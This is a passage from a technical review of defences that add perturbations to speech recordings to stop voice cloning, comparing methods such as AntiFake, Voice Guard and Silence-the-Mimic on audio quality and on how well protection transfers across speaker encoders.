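Voice Guard replaces AntiFake's rough stand-in for masking with a psychoacoustic model, which calculates how strong an added sound can be at each frequency before the speech stops hiding it. The result is called the masking threshold. Li and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. They find the maskers, which are peaks in the speech's spectrum that are above the threshold of hearing and stronger than anything else close by.
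2. They calculate how far each masker's effect spreads. For this they use the Bark scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as the ear does. Near 1,000 Hz, one Bark is about 160 Hz.
3. They add up the effects of all the maskers and the threshold of hearing.

A masker louder than 40 dB hides more sound above its own frequency than below it. On the lower-frequency side, the masking threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark. On the higher-frequency side, the slope is shallower by 0.37 dB per Bark for each decibel by which the masker exceeds 40 dB. For a 70 dB component at 1,000 Hz, the upper slope is 27 − 0.37 × 30, or about 16 dB per Bark. The threshold one Bark up, at roughly 1,165 Hz, is therefore about 11 dB higher than the threshold one Bark down, at roughly 850 Hz. At 80 dB, the upper slope is only about 12 dB per Bark, so louder speech hides more of the sound at higher frequencies.

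The model requires a fixed loudness as input, but a recording has none until someone plays it. Li and colleagues therefore scale each recording so that its strongest component is treated as 96 dB. This makes the threshold an estimate for one assumed volume setting.

Voice Guard uses the threshold only after it has found a perturbation that works. For the first 3,000 iterations, it minimises the same loss as AttackVC's embedding attack, but changes the waveform instead of the spectrogram, which avoids the damage that a vocoder does. It then runs a second stage of 1,500 iterations with the loss

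L = L_vc + α · L_θ

where L_vc is the loss from the first stage and L_θ measures how far the perturbation rises above the masking threshold. A large α gives a quieter perturbation but may undo the protection. Voice Guard repeats the second stage with different values of α, using a binary search to find the largest one that still protects the recording. To check whether a value works, the defender has to run the voice-conversion model, so this way of choosing α is only possible when the defender has a model to run.

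Li and colleagues tested the threshold by removing it. On AdaIN-VC, the system by Chou and colleagues that AttackVC had also targeted, the threshold raised the protected recordings' predicted MOS from 3.71 to 4.07. It also slightly weakened the protection, raising the share of clones that a speaker classifier still attributed to the victim from 10.4% to 13.6%. These MOS figures come from MOSNet rather than NISQA, so they aren't comparable with AntiFake's. Li and colleagues report no listening test.

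### Keeping every change inside a limit

With a penalty, the optimiser can still exceed the masking threshold wherever the gain in protection outweighs the penalty. Silence-the-Mimic sets hard limits instead. Xu divides the recording into overlapping windows of 32 milliseconds and splits each into 257 frequency bands, which gives a grid of time-frequency bins. The method changes only the strength of each bin and leaves its phase (the position of the wave within its cycle) unchanged. An exact inverse can then turn the grid back into a waveform without a vocoder.

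A psychoacoustic model calculates a masking threshold for every bin of the original recording. If the speech in a bin is below the threshold, listeners presumably can't hear it, so the perturbation may weaken it without limit or strengthen it as far as the threshold. If the speech is above the threshold, the perturbation may change the bin by at most 0.15 on a logarithmic scale. An audible bin at 3.00 can therefore move between 2.85 and 3.15. If an update would take it to 3.40, the method sets it to 3.15 instead. The method applies these limits to every bin at the end of each of its 80 iterations.

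The limits replace a quality loss, so the basic method uses the gradient only to move the embedding. However, the limits don't make the perturbation inaudible. Xu describes a strict setting that leaves the audible bins unchanged, but the experiments use the looser one. If the scale uses natural logarithms, which Xu doesn't specify, 0.15 allows a change of up to about 16% in a bin's strength.

Staying within the limits also didn't guarantee good sound. For the synthesizers FreeVC and QuickVC, Xu adds a loss that discourages abrupt changes in the perturbation over time. Without this loss, the predicted MOS fell from 3.80 to 2.74 on FreeVC and from 3.64 to 2.83 on QuickVC, even with the clamping still in place. A masking threshold is calculated separately for each bin and doesn't seem to account for the flickering that results when neighbouring moments change by different amounts.

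### What quality costs on a known encoder

Xu compared the three methods on 500 utterances from VCTK, five from each of 100 speakers. Each method had full access to the target synthesizer's speaker encoder, so AntiFake optimised against that one encoder instead of its usual ensemble. AntiFake ran for its official 1,000 iterations. The table shows the share of clones that the verifier ECAPA-TDNN rejected, followed by the protected recording's PESQ score.

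| Synthesizer | Silence-the-Mimic | AntiFake | Voice Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SoVITS | 95.4%, PESQ 2.54 | 72.6%, PESQ 2.00 | 95.2%, PESQ 1.72 |
| FreeVC | 98.8%, PESQ 2.86 | 77.2%, PESQ 2.04 | 84.4%, PESQ 1.79 |
| QuickVC | 99.6%, PESQ 2.59 | 51.2%, PESQ 2.58 | 97.8%, PESQ 1.73 |
| TriAAN-VC | 65.6%, PESQ 2.36 | 67.2%, PESQ 2.03 | 67.6%, PESQ 1.97 |

Silence-the-Mimic has the best or nearly the best combination on the first three synthesizers. On TriAAN-VC, all three methods protect about equally badly. Voice Guard does better than Silence-the-Mimic on GPT-SoVITS when pyannote.audio is the verifier, which rejects 81.4% of the clones with Voice Guard and 68.8% with Silence-the-Mimic.

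AntiFake's figures depend heavily on how much weight it gives to quality. Xu chose that weight by hand for each synthesizer and then varied it in a separate test, with AntiFake running for 500 iterations. These are the results on FreeVC, with the weight relative to AntiFake's original value:

| Quality weight | Clones rejected by TitaNet | Predicted MOS | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.8% | 1.57 | 1.22 |
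| 2 | 76.8% | 3.22 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 54.6% | 3.32 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 3.80 | 2.99 |

A tenfold change in one AntiFake setting moves the result from strong protection and a badly damaged recording to almost no protection and a good recording. A protection rate for AntiFake is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the quality of the protected recordings. Running more iterations also improves quality and reduces protection. TitaNet rejected 91.6% of the QuickVC clones after 80 iterations and 51.0% after 1,000, while the predicted MOS rose from 2.91 to 3.55. In a long run, AntiFake apparently uses many of the iterations to make the perturbation quieter, which weakens the protection.

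The bottom row also allows a fairer comparison between methods. At the same predicted MOS of 3.80, TitaNet rejected 98.4% of FreeVC's clones after Silence-the-Mimic and 2.8% after AntiFake, with similar PESQ scores (2.86 and 2.99). This suggests that where the perturbation goes matters far more than how much of it there is. Xu doesn't report how many clones the verifiers rejected without any protection, so some of the rejected clones could have failed anyway. There can't have been many for FreeVC, because TitaNet rejected only 2.8% of its clones even after AntiFake. There is no such check for the other synthesizers.

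Changing the weight doesn't always have a predictable effect. On TriAAN-VC, halving it raised TitaNet's rejection rate from 67.4% to 90.2%, as expected, but doubling it also raised the rate, to 99.6%, and cut the predicted MOS from 2.86 to 1.49. Xu suspects that the encoder's variable-length embeddings are the cause. Hard limits avoid tuning this weight, though someone still has to choose the limits. Xu didn't ask any listeners whether the results sound better.

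### Filtering and echoes instead of noise

Hiss and crackle sound suspicious in a clean recording, however carefully a method places them. ClearMask instead changes the speech in three stages, using effects that people are used to hearing, and adds no separate noise signal.

ClearMask starts by removing a few narrow frequency bands from the recording. The spectrogram has 1,025 bands, and ClearMask tries deleting each of the stronger ones in turn, measuring how much the mel-spectrogram changes. It then deletes the 12 bands whose removal changes it most. This stage doesn't use a speaker encoder.

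The next stage uses DeepAFx-ST, an existing network that changes the texture of a recording to match a "style" vector. ClearMask starts with the recording's own style vector and tries reversing the sign of each number in it. It ranks the reversals by how far each one moves the speaker embeddings per unit of distortion, then applies them, best first, until the distortion reaches a limit.

Finally, ClearMask adds a short reverberation. A room's effect on sound can be summarised by its impulse response h, which is the series of echoes that follows a single click. Adding the room's sound to a recording x means calculating

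y[n] = Σₖ h[k] · x[n − k]

so each output sample is a weighted sum of the current sample and earlier ones. With a weight of 1 for the current sample and 0.3 for the sample 5 milliseconds earlier, listeners would get the speech plus one quiet echo. Wang and colleagues keep h shorter than 30 milliseconds, because people hear reflections that early as part of the original sound. They pick an impulse response measured in a real room, and then use gradients from three speaker encoders to adjust it so that the embeddings move towards another speaker's.

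Reverberation still perturbs the recording, but the perturbation consists of delayed copies of the speech. It gets louder when the speaker does, contains mostly the same frequencies, and dies away almost at once when they pause, so the speech should mask much of it. Reverberation is less flexible than changing the waveform directly, because at 48 kHz h has at most 1,440 numbers to adjust, while one second of waveform has 48,000. That may be why ClearMask needs the other stages. When YourTTS cloned the recordings, ECAPA-TDNN rejected 83.5% of the clones after reverberation alone and 99.8% after all three stages.

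| | ClearMask | AntiFake |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted MOS | 3.12 | 2.82 |
| STOI | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| PEAQ | 4.26 | 2.41 |

The MOS difference is small compared with the spread between recordings, about 0.7 for both methods. Wang and colleagues describe PEAQ as a listener rating from "very noisy" to "imperceptible noise", which favours a method designed to add no noise. The STOI of 0.65 is surprisingly low for effects that are supposed to be barely noticeable. Wang and colleagues also had 28 people compare clones with the real speaker, but they don't report a test of whether the protected recordings still sound like that speaker. Such a test matters because both filtering and style transfer change the tone of a voice.

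### Noise that people expect

Sang and Liu (2025), in *SceneGuard*, give up on hiding the noise and try to make it seem normal. Their reasoning is that nobody is surprised by traffic in a video filmed on a street. SceneGuard identifies the setting of a recording, or asks the user for it, and picks a matching clip from a library of 50,000 background sounds recorded in ten kinds of urban places. It then mixes the two:

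x′(t) = x(t) + γ · m(t) · n(t)

where n is the background sound, γ is its overall volume, and m(t) turns it up or down from moment to moment, between 0 and 1. Over 50 iterations, SceneGuard adjusts γ and m to reduce the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and mixed recordings. It keeps the SNR between 10 and 20 dB, which means that the background has between a tenth and a hundredth of the speech's power.

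The protection is weak. The similarity fell only from 1.000 to 0.945, compared with 0.968 for ordinary Gaussian noise in the same SNR range. Sang and Liu stress that the drop is statistically significant, but that doesn't show it is large enough to matter. In their zero-shot cloning test, the share of clones that counted as successful fell from 20.0% to 13.3%. They don't give the number of attempts, but these percentages would fit as few as 15, with successes falling from three to two. They present SceneGuard mainly as a defence against people who train a model on the recordings, but they didn't train one and used the change in embeddings as a substitute.

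This poor result makes sense because SceneGuard can adjust the volume of the traffic but can't reshape the sound, whereas AntiFake can adjust every sample of its perturbation. Adjusting the volume does help somewhat, since mixing in background sound without this adjustment reduced the similarity only to 0.972.

The speech stays very clear, with an STOI of 0.986. The PESQ score is only 2.03, about the same as AntiFake's in most of Xu's tests, but PESQ doesn't measure whether a sound such as a passing bus fits the scene. Only listeners could judge that, and Sang and Liu report no listening test. Their speech recordings also came from audiobooks, where a passing bus would sound out of place.

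## Optimising against several speaker encoders at once

In Xu's comparison, every method had access to the encoder it needed to fool. Someone posting a video doesn't have access to the cloner's encoder, and AttackVC protected less well even against a near copy of the encoder it had used. AntiFake computes its perturbation on several surrogate encoders at once (an encoder ensemble), because a change that fools all of them may also fool the cloner's.

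### Why fooling several encoders might fool another

Yu and colleagues start from the fact that all speaker encoders have to tell voices apart regardless of the words spoken. If only some properties of a voice are reliable enough for this, every good encoder should use roughly the same ones. A perturbation that changes those properties should then move the embedding even in an encoder the defender has never seen. They also assume that a cloner can't avoid this effect by choosing an unusual encoder, because an encoder that didn't use those properties would produce poor clones.

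Speaker encoders trained for the same task may still rely on different features, because many features of real voices are correlated. For example, a longer vocal tract lowers all of a voice's resonances at once, so one encoder could follow the lowest resonance and another the highest, and both would separate real speakers equally well. A perturbation can break this correlation by shifting the resonance that one encoder uses without changing the other.

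Optimising against an ensemble should help a perturbation work on an unknown encoder, because it favours changes that affect several encoders. Suppose a perturbation can change three features of a recording by the amounts a, b and c. If encoder 1's output moves by a + c and encoder 2's by b + c, the total movement is a + b + 2c. The third feature counts twice because both encoders use it, so the optimisation will favour changing it. The output of an unknown encoder that relies on the same feature will then move too.

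If the two encoders had no feature in common, the total would be a + b. The optimisation would add two separate perturbations to the recording, one for each encoder. These would fool both surrogates but might have no effect on an unknown encoder. Success against the surrogates is therefore no evidence for the hypothesis, which needs a test on an encoder outside the ensemble.

For images, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that transfer keeps improving as the number of surrogate models grows, and their attacks fooled even proprietary models such as GPT-4o more than 90% of the time. For audio, *SongBsAb* (2024), a method for protecting singing voices, averages its losses over several encoders for the singer's identity and several for the lyrics. Averaging improved transfer, as did a separate loss that makes the parts of the perturbation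 depend less on one another, and using both worked best.

### AntiFake's four surrogates

Yu and colleagues chose encoders that differ in design, size and training data, to make them less likely to share a quirk that the cloner's encoder lacks.

| Encoder | Architecture | Numbers in the embedding | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN | Variational autoencoder, 32 layers | 128 | VCTK, 109 speakers |
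| GE2E | LSTM, 3 layers | 256 | Custom collection, 18,000 speakers |
| H/ASP | ResNet, 34 layers | 512 | VoxCeleb 2, 6,000 speakers |
| ViT | Transformer, 31 layers | 1,024 | Proprietary |

AdaIN is the speaker encoder from Chou's model, and GE2E is named after the training loss of Wan and colleagues. An LSTM processes a recording in order and carries a memory forward, a ResNet detects local patterns in the spectrogram, and a transformer compares all parts of its input with one another. ViT normally means vision transformer, an image network, but AntiFake's code needs weight files from a synthesizer called Tortoise, so the ViT encoder here is presumably Tortoise's own.

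In each iteration, AntiFake passes the same perturbed waveform through every encoder and gets one identity loss from each. It backpropagates these losses together, so the gradient at each audio sample is the sum of the encoders' gradients:

∇L = ∇L_AdaIN + ∇L_GE2E + ∇L_H/ASP + ∇L_ViT

If the four gradients at one sample are −3, −2, −1 and +4, the total is −2. The optimisation then raises that sample to lower the total loss, even though this makes the perturbation less effective against ViT, whose gradient is +4. The encoders can share a perturbation only because AntiFake changes the waveform, the one input they have in common. AttackVC perturbed each model's own kind of spectrogram, so its perturbations could not be added together.

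Yu and colleagues don't mention weighting the encoders differently. This could matter because AntiFake's distance adds up the differences between individual numbers in the embeddings, so encoders with longer embeddings could dominate the optimisation. If every number moved by 0.1, the distance would be 12.8 for AdaIN and 102.4 for ViT. Any imbalance doesn't seem to have caused serious trouble, since the full ensemble worked almost perfectly against AdaIN's own synthesizer and Yu and colleagues saw no clear link between embedding length and protection.

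The released AntiFake code uses three encoders by default, fewer than the ensemble in the paper. Yu and colleagues chose this default to save computing resources, but they don't name the three encoders in the accompanying notes. Users can switch each encoder on or off.

### How the test clones were chosen

For the main test, Yu and colleagues took five recordings from each of 100 speakers, 25 from each of four public speech collections. They wrote a list of 24 sentences that someone might plausibly fake, drawing partly on Twitter posts and the spoken passwords that banks use. Five synthesizers then each used every recording to clone the speaker's voice saying each sentence, producing 60,000 clones (100 × 5 × 24 × 5).

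Four of the synthesizers are open source: AdaptVC, SV2TTS, YourTTS and Tortoise. (Yu and colleagues cite the AUTOVC paper for AdaptVC, but their description and results fit Chou's model.) The fifth is ElevenLabs, a commercial service whose encoder is secret. Yu and colleagues tested the clones on two older statistical verifiers, GMM-UBM and ivector-PLDA, and on Microsoft Azure's commercial verifier.

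From the 60,000 clones, Yu and colleagues selected those that fooled at least one verifier and also sounded like the victim to a human listener. They sampled 600 of these, with 200 that had fooled each verifier. They then protected the recordings used to make these clones, cloned the voices again and counted how many of the new clones the verifier rejected. This test produced the rejection rates of at least 98.5% in the comparison of the threshold and target schemes.

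These rates probably come from 800 trials per verifier, because Yu and colleagues chose four target speakers for each victim recording. One reported rate, 98.75%, supports this because it equals 790 out of 800 but would require 197.5 clones out of 200. Trials that share a recording are likely to succeed or fail together, so these 800 trials provide less evidence than 800 independent ones would.

The filter makes a high protection rate harder to achieve. Suppose a verifier already rejects 60 out of 100 unprotected clones. A perturbation that did nothing would score 60% if the test counted all 100, but 0% if it counted only the 40 that passed. Xu's rejection rates have no such filter, so they aren't directly comparable.

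The result doesn't show how often cloning worked in the first place. Good synthesizers may also have supplied more of the 600 clones than poor ones, and Yu and colleagues don't report how many came from each. If most came from synthesizers whose encoders were in the ensemble, the headline rate mainly measures white-box protection.

The filter could also have inflated the rate through luck. Some synthesizers produce a different clone every time, so a clone that barely passed might fail on a second attempt even without protection. But when Yu and colleagues protected the recordings with AdaIN alone, none of the new clones from YourTTS or ElevenLabs failed, so luck can't explain much of the rate for those two synthesizers.

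### What happens when an encoder is missing

That result comes from an ablation study, in which Yu and colleagues repeated the test with parts of the ensemble removed. Each cell in the table below gives the protection rate, followed by the listeners' rating, from 1 to 5, of how different the clone sounded from the victim. AdaptVC uses the AdaIN encoder, SV2TTS uses GE2E, YourTTS uses H/ASP and Tortoise uses ViT. Bold marks the cells where the synthesizer's own encoder was in the ensemble.

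| Encoders used | AdaptVC | SV2TTS | YourTTS | Tortoise | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN | **99.6%, 4.82** | 20.4%, 2.42 | 0%, 1.63 | 3.2%, 1.42 | 0%, 1.20 |
| GE2E | 4.8%, 1.30 | **100%, 4.88** | 1.2%, 1.10 | 20.6%, 2.78 | 16.8%, 1.25 |
| H/ASP | 5.6%, 1.64 | 0%, 1.20 | **100%, 4.84** | 0%, 1.45 | 13.6%, 2.34 |
| ViT | 3.2%, 1.34 | 1.2%, 1.30 | 0%, 1.48 | **100%, 4.31** | 8.6%, 2.34 |
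| AdaIN + GE2E | **100%, 4.21** | **99.8%, 4.33** | 3.6%, 1.74 | 36.8%, 3.21 | 88.6%, 4.11 |
| GE2E + ViT | 13.6%, 2.01 | **100%, 4.83** | 8.6%, 1.96 | **79.8%, 3.98** | 84.8%, 3.78 |
| AdaIN + GE2E + H/ASP | **100%, 4.67** | **99.8%, 4.22** | **100%, 4.39** | 24.6%, 2.28 | 90.6%, 4.26 |
| GE2E + H/ASP + ViT | 74.8%, 3.88 | **100%, 4.63** | **100%, 4.16** | **98.6%, 4.40** | 92.0%, 4.40 |
| All four | **99.4%, 4.80** | **100%, 4.89** | **99.8%, 4.90** | **99.2%, 4.73** | 97.7%, 4.84 |

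A perturbation computed on one encoder protects almost perfectly against the synthesizer that uses that encoder, but the average protection rate against the other three open-source synthesizers is only 5%. Listeners mostly rated those clones below 2 for dissimilarity, which is consistent with the verifiers' results. This suggests that good encoders don't all rely on the same features, because otherwise a change that completely fools one should fool the others much more often.

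With all four encoders, every open-source synthesizer is in bold, so the bottom row tests transfer only on ElevenLabs. For the open-source synthesizers, the evidence about transfer has to come from combinations that leave out the synthesizer's own encoder. The table has six such cells with two or three encoders:

- AdaptVC without AdaIN: 13.6% with two encoders and 74.8% with three.
- YourTTS without H/ASP: 3.6% and 8.6%, both with two encoders.
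- Tortoise without ViT: 36.8% with two encoders and 24.6% with three.

The average across the six synthesizers is 27%, but they vary too much for it to predict the result for any one of them. AdaptVC best supports the hypothesis. Optimising against GE2E, H/ASP and ViT separately protects 4.8%, 5.6% and 3.2% of its clones, while optimising against all three together protects 74.8%, far more than the sum. Tortoise is the clearest evidence against the hypothesis, since adding H/ASP to AdaIN and GE2E lowered the protection rate and reduced the dissimilarity rating from 3.21 to 2.28.

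Every ensemble Yu and colleagues tested included GE2E, so they have no result for transfer to SV2TTS. Every three-encoder ensemble also included H/ASP, so they didn't test transfer from three encoders to YourTTS, the synthesizer against which transfer was weakest. Testing AdaIN, GE2E and ViT together against it would have been especially useful.

### The reply on overlapping encoders

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the open-source synthesizers share encoders with the ensemble, but argue that this doesn't undermine their black-box claim. They point out that AntiFake protected against ElevenLabs, whose encoder they didn't know, and that in their ablation there was some transfer between different encoders, with protection generally rising as the ensemble grew.

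Much of the rise would occur even without transfer, because each added encoder also covers one more of the four open-source synthesizers in the test. One encoder would protect against one of the four, two against two, and so on. The next table compares the average protection rate on those four with the rate that coverage alone would give.

| Encoders in the ensemble | Expected with no transfer | Average in the ablation |
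|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 75% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 99.6% |

Coverage alone would produce nearly all of the increase. Transfer adds about 4 points with one encoder, 5 with two and 12 with three, and most of those 12 points come from AdaptVC.

The ElevenLabs results make a much stronger case for combining encoders. None of the four encoders gave more than 16.8% protection when used alone, so ElevenLabs probably wasn't using any of them, which would make this a true black-box test. Two encoders were enough to raise the rate above 84%, and all four raised it to 97.7%. Listeners' average ratings of the clones also rose sharply, from 1.20 with AdaIN alone and 1.25 with GE2E alone to 4.11 when AntiFake used both.

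It isn't clear why the same pair protected so many more clones on ElevenLabs than the 3.6% it protected on YourTTS. ElevenLabs's encoder may use a wider range of features, including some that both AdaIN and GE2E use. Or each perturbation may move the embedding part of the way, but not far enough on its own to change the verdict. Nobody outside the company can check, and the service may have changed since 2023. Every other rate in the table is a multiple of 0.2%, as it would be with 500 clones, so the 97.7% figure may come from a different number of clones, which Yu and colleagues don't give.

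AntiFake's own tests show strong transfer to one commercial synthesizer, ElevenLabs, and mostly poor transfer between the open-source ones. Yu and colleagues fairly call their result an "initial clue of transferability", but the abstract's claim of "over 95% protection rate even to unknown black-box models" is based only on ElevenLabs.

### What extra encoders cost

Each encoder added to the ensemble makes the protected recording sound worse. The predicted MOS falls from about 3.8 with one encoder to 3.6 with two, 3.5 with three and 3.37 with all four. Quality also varies more across recordings, with a standard deviation of 0.60 for the full ensemble and 0.20 to 0.37 for single encoders, so some recordings lose much more quality than the average.

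Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger set of features, which takes more perturbation to disrupt. This is reasonable, but it fits separate perturbations at least as well as shared features. If all the encoders relied on the same features, a perturbation that disrupted those features for one encoder would need little added to fool the others.

The drop also makes the ablation harder to interpret, because larger ensembles had both more encoders and, it seems, more perturbation. Some of the improvement on AdaptVC and ElevenLabs might come from the added noise. A fair test, which Yu and colleagues didn't run, would use the perceptual penalties to compare one encoder with four at the same sound quality. Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, since the set of three encoders that protected only 24.6% of Tortoise's clones had a slightly lower MOS (3.46) than the set that protected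 74.8% of AdaptVC's (3.50).

Adding a second encoder can also weaken protection. Perturbations optimised against ViT alone protected against all of Tortoise's clones, but those optimised against both ViT and GE2E protected against only 79.8%. A perturbation optimised against two encoders may work less well on either, even when it is louder.

### Looking for the shared features

Yu and colleagues also looked for the shared features directly, using the comparison between real and time-shuffled perturbations that told AttackVC's two types of encoder apart. They ran it on each of the four encoders and on the full ensemble, with four standard summaries of a voice. If the real perturbation changes a summary by Δ_real and the shuffled one changes it by Δ_shuffled, the score is

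|Δ_real − Δ_shuffled| / |Δ_shuffled|

If the shuffled noise changes a summary by 2 and the real perturbation changes it by 5, the score is 1.5. If both change it equally, the score is 0, and the summary presumably has little to do with the protection.

MFCC and LFCC both summarise the overall shape of the spectrum, but MFCC spaces its frequency bands according to human hearing, while LFCC spaces them evenly. LPC describes the voice as a filter that predicts each audio sample from the ones before it, and LSF represents the same filter in a different form.

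| Encoders used | MFCC | LFCC | LPC | LSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| GE2E | 0.28 | 1.28 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| H/ASP | 0.12 | 0.66 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| ViT | 0.21 | 3.24 | 6.33 | 0.28 |
| All four | 0.23 | 0.83 | 1.22 | 0.20 |

MFCC scores highest for AdaIN, LFCC for GE2E, and LPC for H/ASP and ViT. Yu and colleagues single out LPC as potentially important, but since no voice feature mattered for every encoder, they advise against designing a perturbation around just one.

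The encoders seem to respond to different properties of the sound, which would count against the hypothesis, but the measure is not very reliable. The score divides by the change from the shuffled noise, so it can become huge when that change is small. It also doesn't show whether the real perturbation changes a summary more or less than the shuffled noise does. If the shuffled noise changes it by 2, the score is 0.5 whether the real perturbation changes it by 1 or by 3. LPC and LSF describe the same filter but score 6.33 and 0.28 for ViT, and a reliable measure of what the encoder responds to shouldn't depend so much on how the filter is represented.

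The encoders might still share features that none of these summaries capture. AntiFake's success at switching the gender of clones supports the idea that encoders share broad features but not the finer ones that separate individuals. That would help explain why transfer is sometimes strong but unreliable.

### How later methods combine their losses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *E2E-VGuard*, use six feature extractors. Four are encoders from the synthesizers VITS, GPT-SoVITS, CosyVoice and StyleTTS2. Another is WavLM, a general speech network that they use for speaker verification. The last isn't a network at all, but the MFCC calculation, which they include to disturb synthesizers that convert the reference audio into tokens. Without a target speaker, E2E-VGuard minimises

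L_fea = Σᵢ cos(Eᵢ(x), Eᵢ(x′)) + cos(M(x), M(x′))

where x is the original recording, x′ is the protected one, the Eᵢ are the five encoders and M is the MFCC calculation. With a target, it maximises the similarity to the target's features instead. The full method also includes a loss that makes speech recognition software transcribe the wrong words and another that limits how audible the perturbation is.

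Equal weights are safer here than in AntiFake, because cosine similarity stays between −1 and 1 however long the embedding is. But a plain sum still lets success on easy encoders offset failure on difficult ones. Similarities of −0.8 and 0.8 have the same sum as two similarities of 0, but in the first case one encoder still places the recording close to the real speaker. AntiFake's segment weights address the same problem within a recording, but neither paper describes weighting encoders this way.

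Zhang and colleagues tested the feature loss by removing it entirely. They trained synthesizers further on protected recordings and measured the cosine similarity between the clones and the real speaker. On GPT-SoVITS, the similarity was 0.123 with the full method and 0.409 without the feature loss, compared with 0.685 for unprotected recordings. On VITS, the figures were 0.106, 0.177 and 0.710, so the other losses provided most of the protection there.

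This shows that the feature loss helps, but not that six extractors are better than one. Zhang and colleagues never tested the ensemble with an extractor removed, so the contribution of each is unknown. The ablation also used two synthesizers whose extractors were in the ensemble, the same overlap as in AntiFake's tests. The wider evaluation does include synthesizers whose extractors were not in the ensemble.

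Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CloneShield*, have a more careful way of combining losses, but use it to combine recordings rather than encoders. CloneShield first looks for one perturbation that protects a group of up to five recordings. Each recording gives its own loss and gradient, and these can conflict. The Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) chooses weights αᵢ that are never negative and add up to one, so as to minimise

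‖Σᵢ αᵢ gᵢ‖²

where gᵢ is the gradient for recording i. Suppose two recordings have the gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1). Their plain sum is (2, 1), and a small step against it reduces the first loss but increases the second, because (2, 1) · (−1, 1) = −1. MGDA gives the gradients weights of about 0.29 and 0.71, which produces the direction (0.18, 0.71). Its dot product with each gradient is about 0.53, so a small step reduces both losses equally.

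The same calculation would work with one gradient per encoder, and would stop the optimisation from improving the attack on some encoders by weakening it on another. However, CloneShield optimises against a single synthesizer at a time, with full access to it. It calls its perturbation "universal" because it works across recordings, not across synthesizers. Li and colleagues counted a clone as blocked if its similarity to the real speaker fell below 0.50. In these white-box tests, with recordings in groups of five, CloneShield blocked 100% of clones from YourTTS, 93% to 96% from XTTSv2 and 79% to 86% from IndexTTS, depending on the speech collection.

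CloneShield's ablations vary the size of the perturbation and remove the second stage, which adjusts the shared perturbation separately for each recording. They don't compare MGDA against equal weights, so the benefit of MGDA over equal weights is untested. Before the second stage, the shared perturbation was less protective when it had to cover more recordings. On LibriSpeech, the clones' similarity to the real speaker was 0.347 when the perturbation covered one recording, 0.501 for three and 0.569 for five. The second stage reduced all three to below 0.08, so most of the protection for larger groups came from fitting the perturbation to each recording.

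Other recent methods use only one surrogate. In their benchmark, Jin and colleagues ran SafeSpeech, POP and Enkidu with a single surrogate model each. Pu, Feng and colleagues (2025) also use one speaker verification model in *FreeTalk*, and they criticise AntiFake for assuming that the cloner's encoder resembles its surrogates. They restrict the perturbation to a middle band of frequencies, where they expect to find most of the information about the speaker. During optimisation, they also add random noise to the recording, shift it in time and change its volume, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact timing or loudness.

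Perturbing one frequency band avoids the computation needed to run several encoders, but it still relies on AntiFake's assumption. The perturbation can transfer only if the cloner's synthesizer also takes the speaker's identity from that band, which is another version of the shared-features hypothesis.

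## Tests on synthesizers whose speaker encoder was not in the ensemble

In Yu and colleagues' main test, only ElevenLabs seems to have used an encoder outside AntiFake's ensemble, and AntiFake blocked 97.7% of its clones. Other groups have since tested AntiFake on more synthesizers, mostly as a baseline for their own methods. When AntiFake used several encoders, it blocked between about half and all of the clones in these tests. Much of that variation comes from differences in how loud the perturbation was and which clones the researchers counted.

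### OpenVoice and SeedVC

Fan and colleagues ran the most informative of these tests. They studied how cloners can remove protection, so they had no rival protective method to promote. If anything, their argument depends on the protection working before anyone tries to remove it.

The experiment used five recordings from each of 25 speakers in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook speech. Six synthesizers cloned every recording, and the 739 of 750 clones that passed at least one of two verifiers were kept. The verifiers were ECAPA-TDNN and Resemblyzer, an open-source encoder of the kind that Wan and colleagues trained, and both had equal error rates below 2% on this data. The recordings were then protected with AntiFake's default settings, using all four encoders and the target scheme, and the synthesizers cloned the voices again without fine-tuning.

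| Synthesizer | Encoder in AntiFake's ensemble | Pass rate, ECAPA-TDNN | Pass rate, Resemblyzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | Yes | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| SV2TTS | Yes | 1.9% | 0% |
| Tortoise | Yes | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| DiffVC | Yes | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| OpenVoice V2 | No | 43.3% | 40.5% |
| SeedVC | No | 33.1% | 45.5% |

Judging by the rates, each column probably counts only clones that had passed the same verifier before protection. For example, OpenVoice's 43.3% fits 45 out of 104 clones, and its 40.5% fits 47 out of 116. If so, the pass rate without protection was 100%, and AntiFake blocked 57% to 60% of OpenVoice's clones and 54% to 67% of SeedVC's. With so few clones, each of these figures could be off by nine or ten points in either direction by chance, and probably by more, because every speaker supplied five recordings. The gap between the known and unknown encoders is much too large to be due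 to chance.

AntiFake probably fell short on OpenVoice because it had optimised against other encoders, not because OpenVoice is hard to protect against. When Fan and colleagues computed AttackVC's and Voice Guard's perturbations on OpenVoice's own encoder, both verifiers rejected every clone. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the researchers tuned those two methods separately for each synthesizer and don't report how the protected recordings sounded.

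SeedVC is a less clean test of transfer. AttackVC and Voice Guard couldn't bring its pass rate below 20% even with full access. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the extra spectral features that SeedVC takes from the reference recording. Some of the speaker's identity probably bypasses the embedding, so a perturbation could fool SeedVC's encoder completely and still leave a recognisable clone.

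Nobody has checked these results with listeners. Fan and colleagues asked 20 people to compare clones with the real speakers, but they picked the protection method and synthesizer at random for each sample, so the answers can't be used to measure how well AntiFake works on the two unknown encoders specifically.

### ElevenLabs in 2026

Xu repeated the ElevenLabs test in 2026 with the same 500 VCTK clips as in the white-box comparison, using the encoders of SV2TTS, AdaptVC and YourTTS as surrogates.

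| Method | Clones rejected | Predicted MOS | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 81.8% | 2.30 | 1.22 |
| Silence-the-Mimic | 71.5% | 3.37 | 2.47 |

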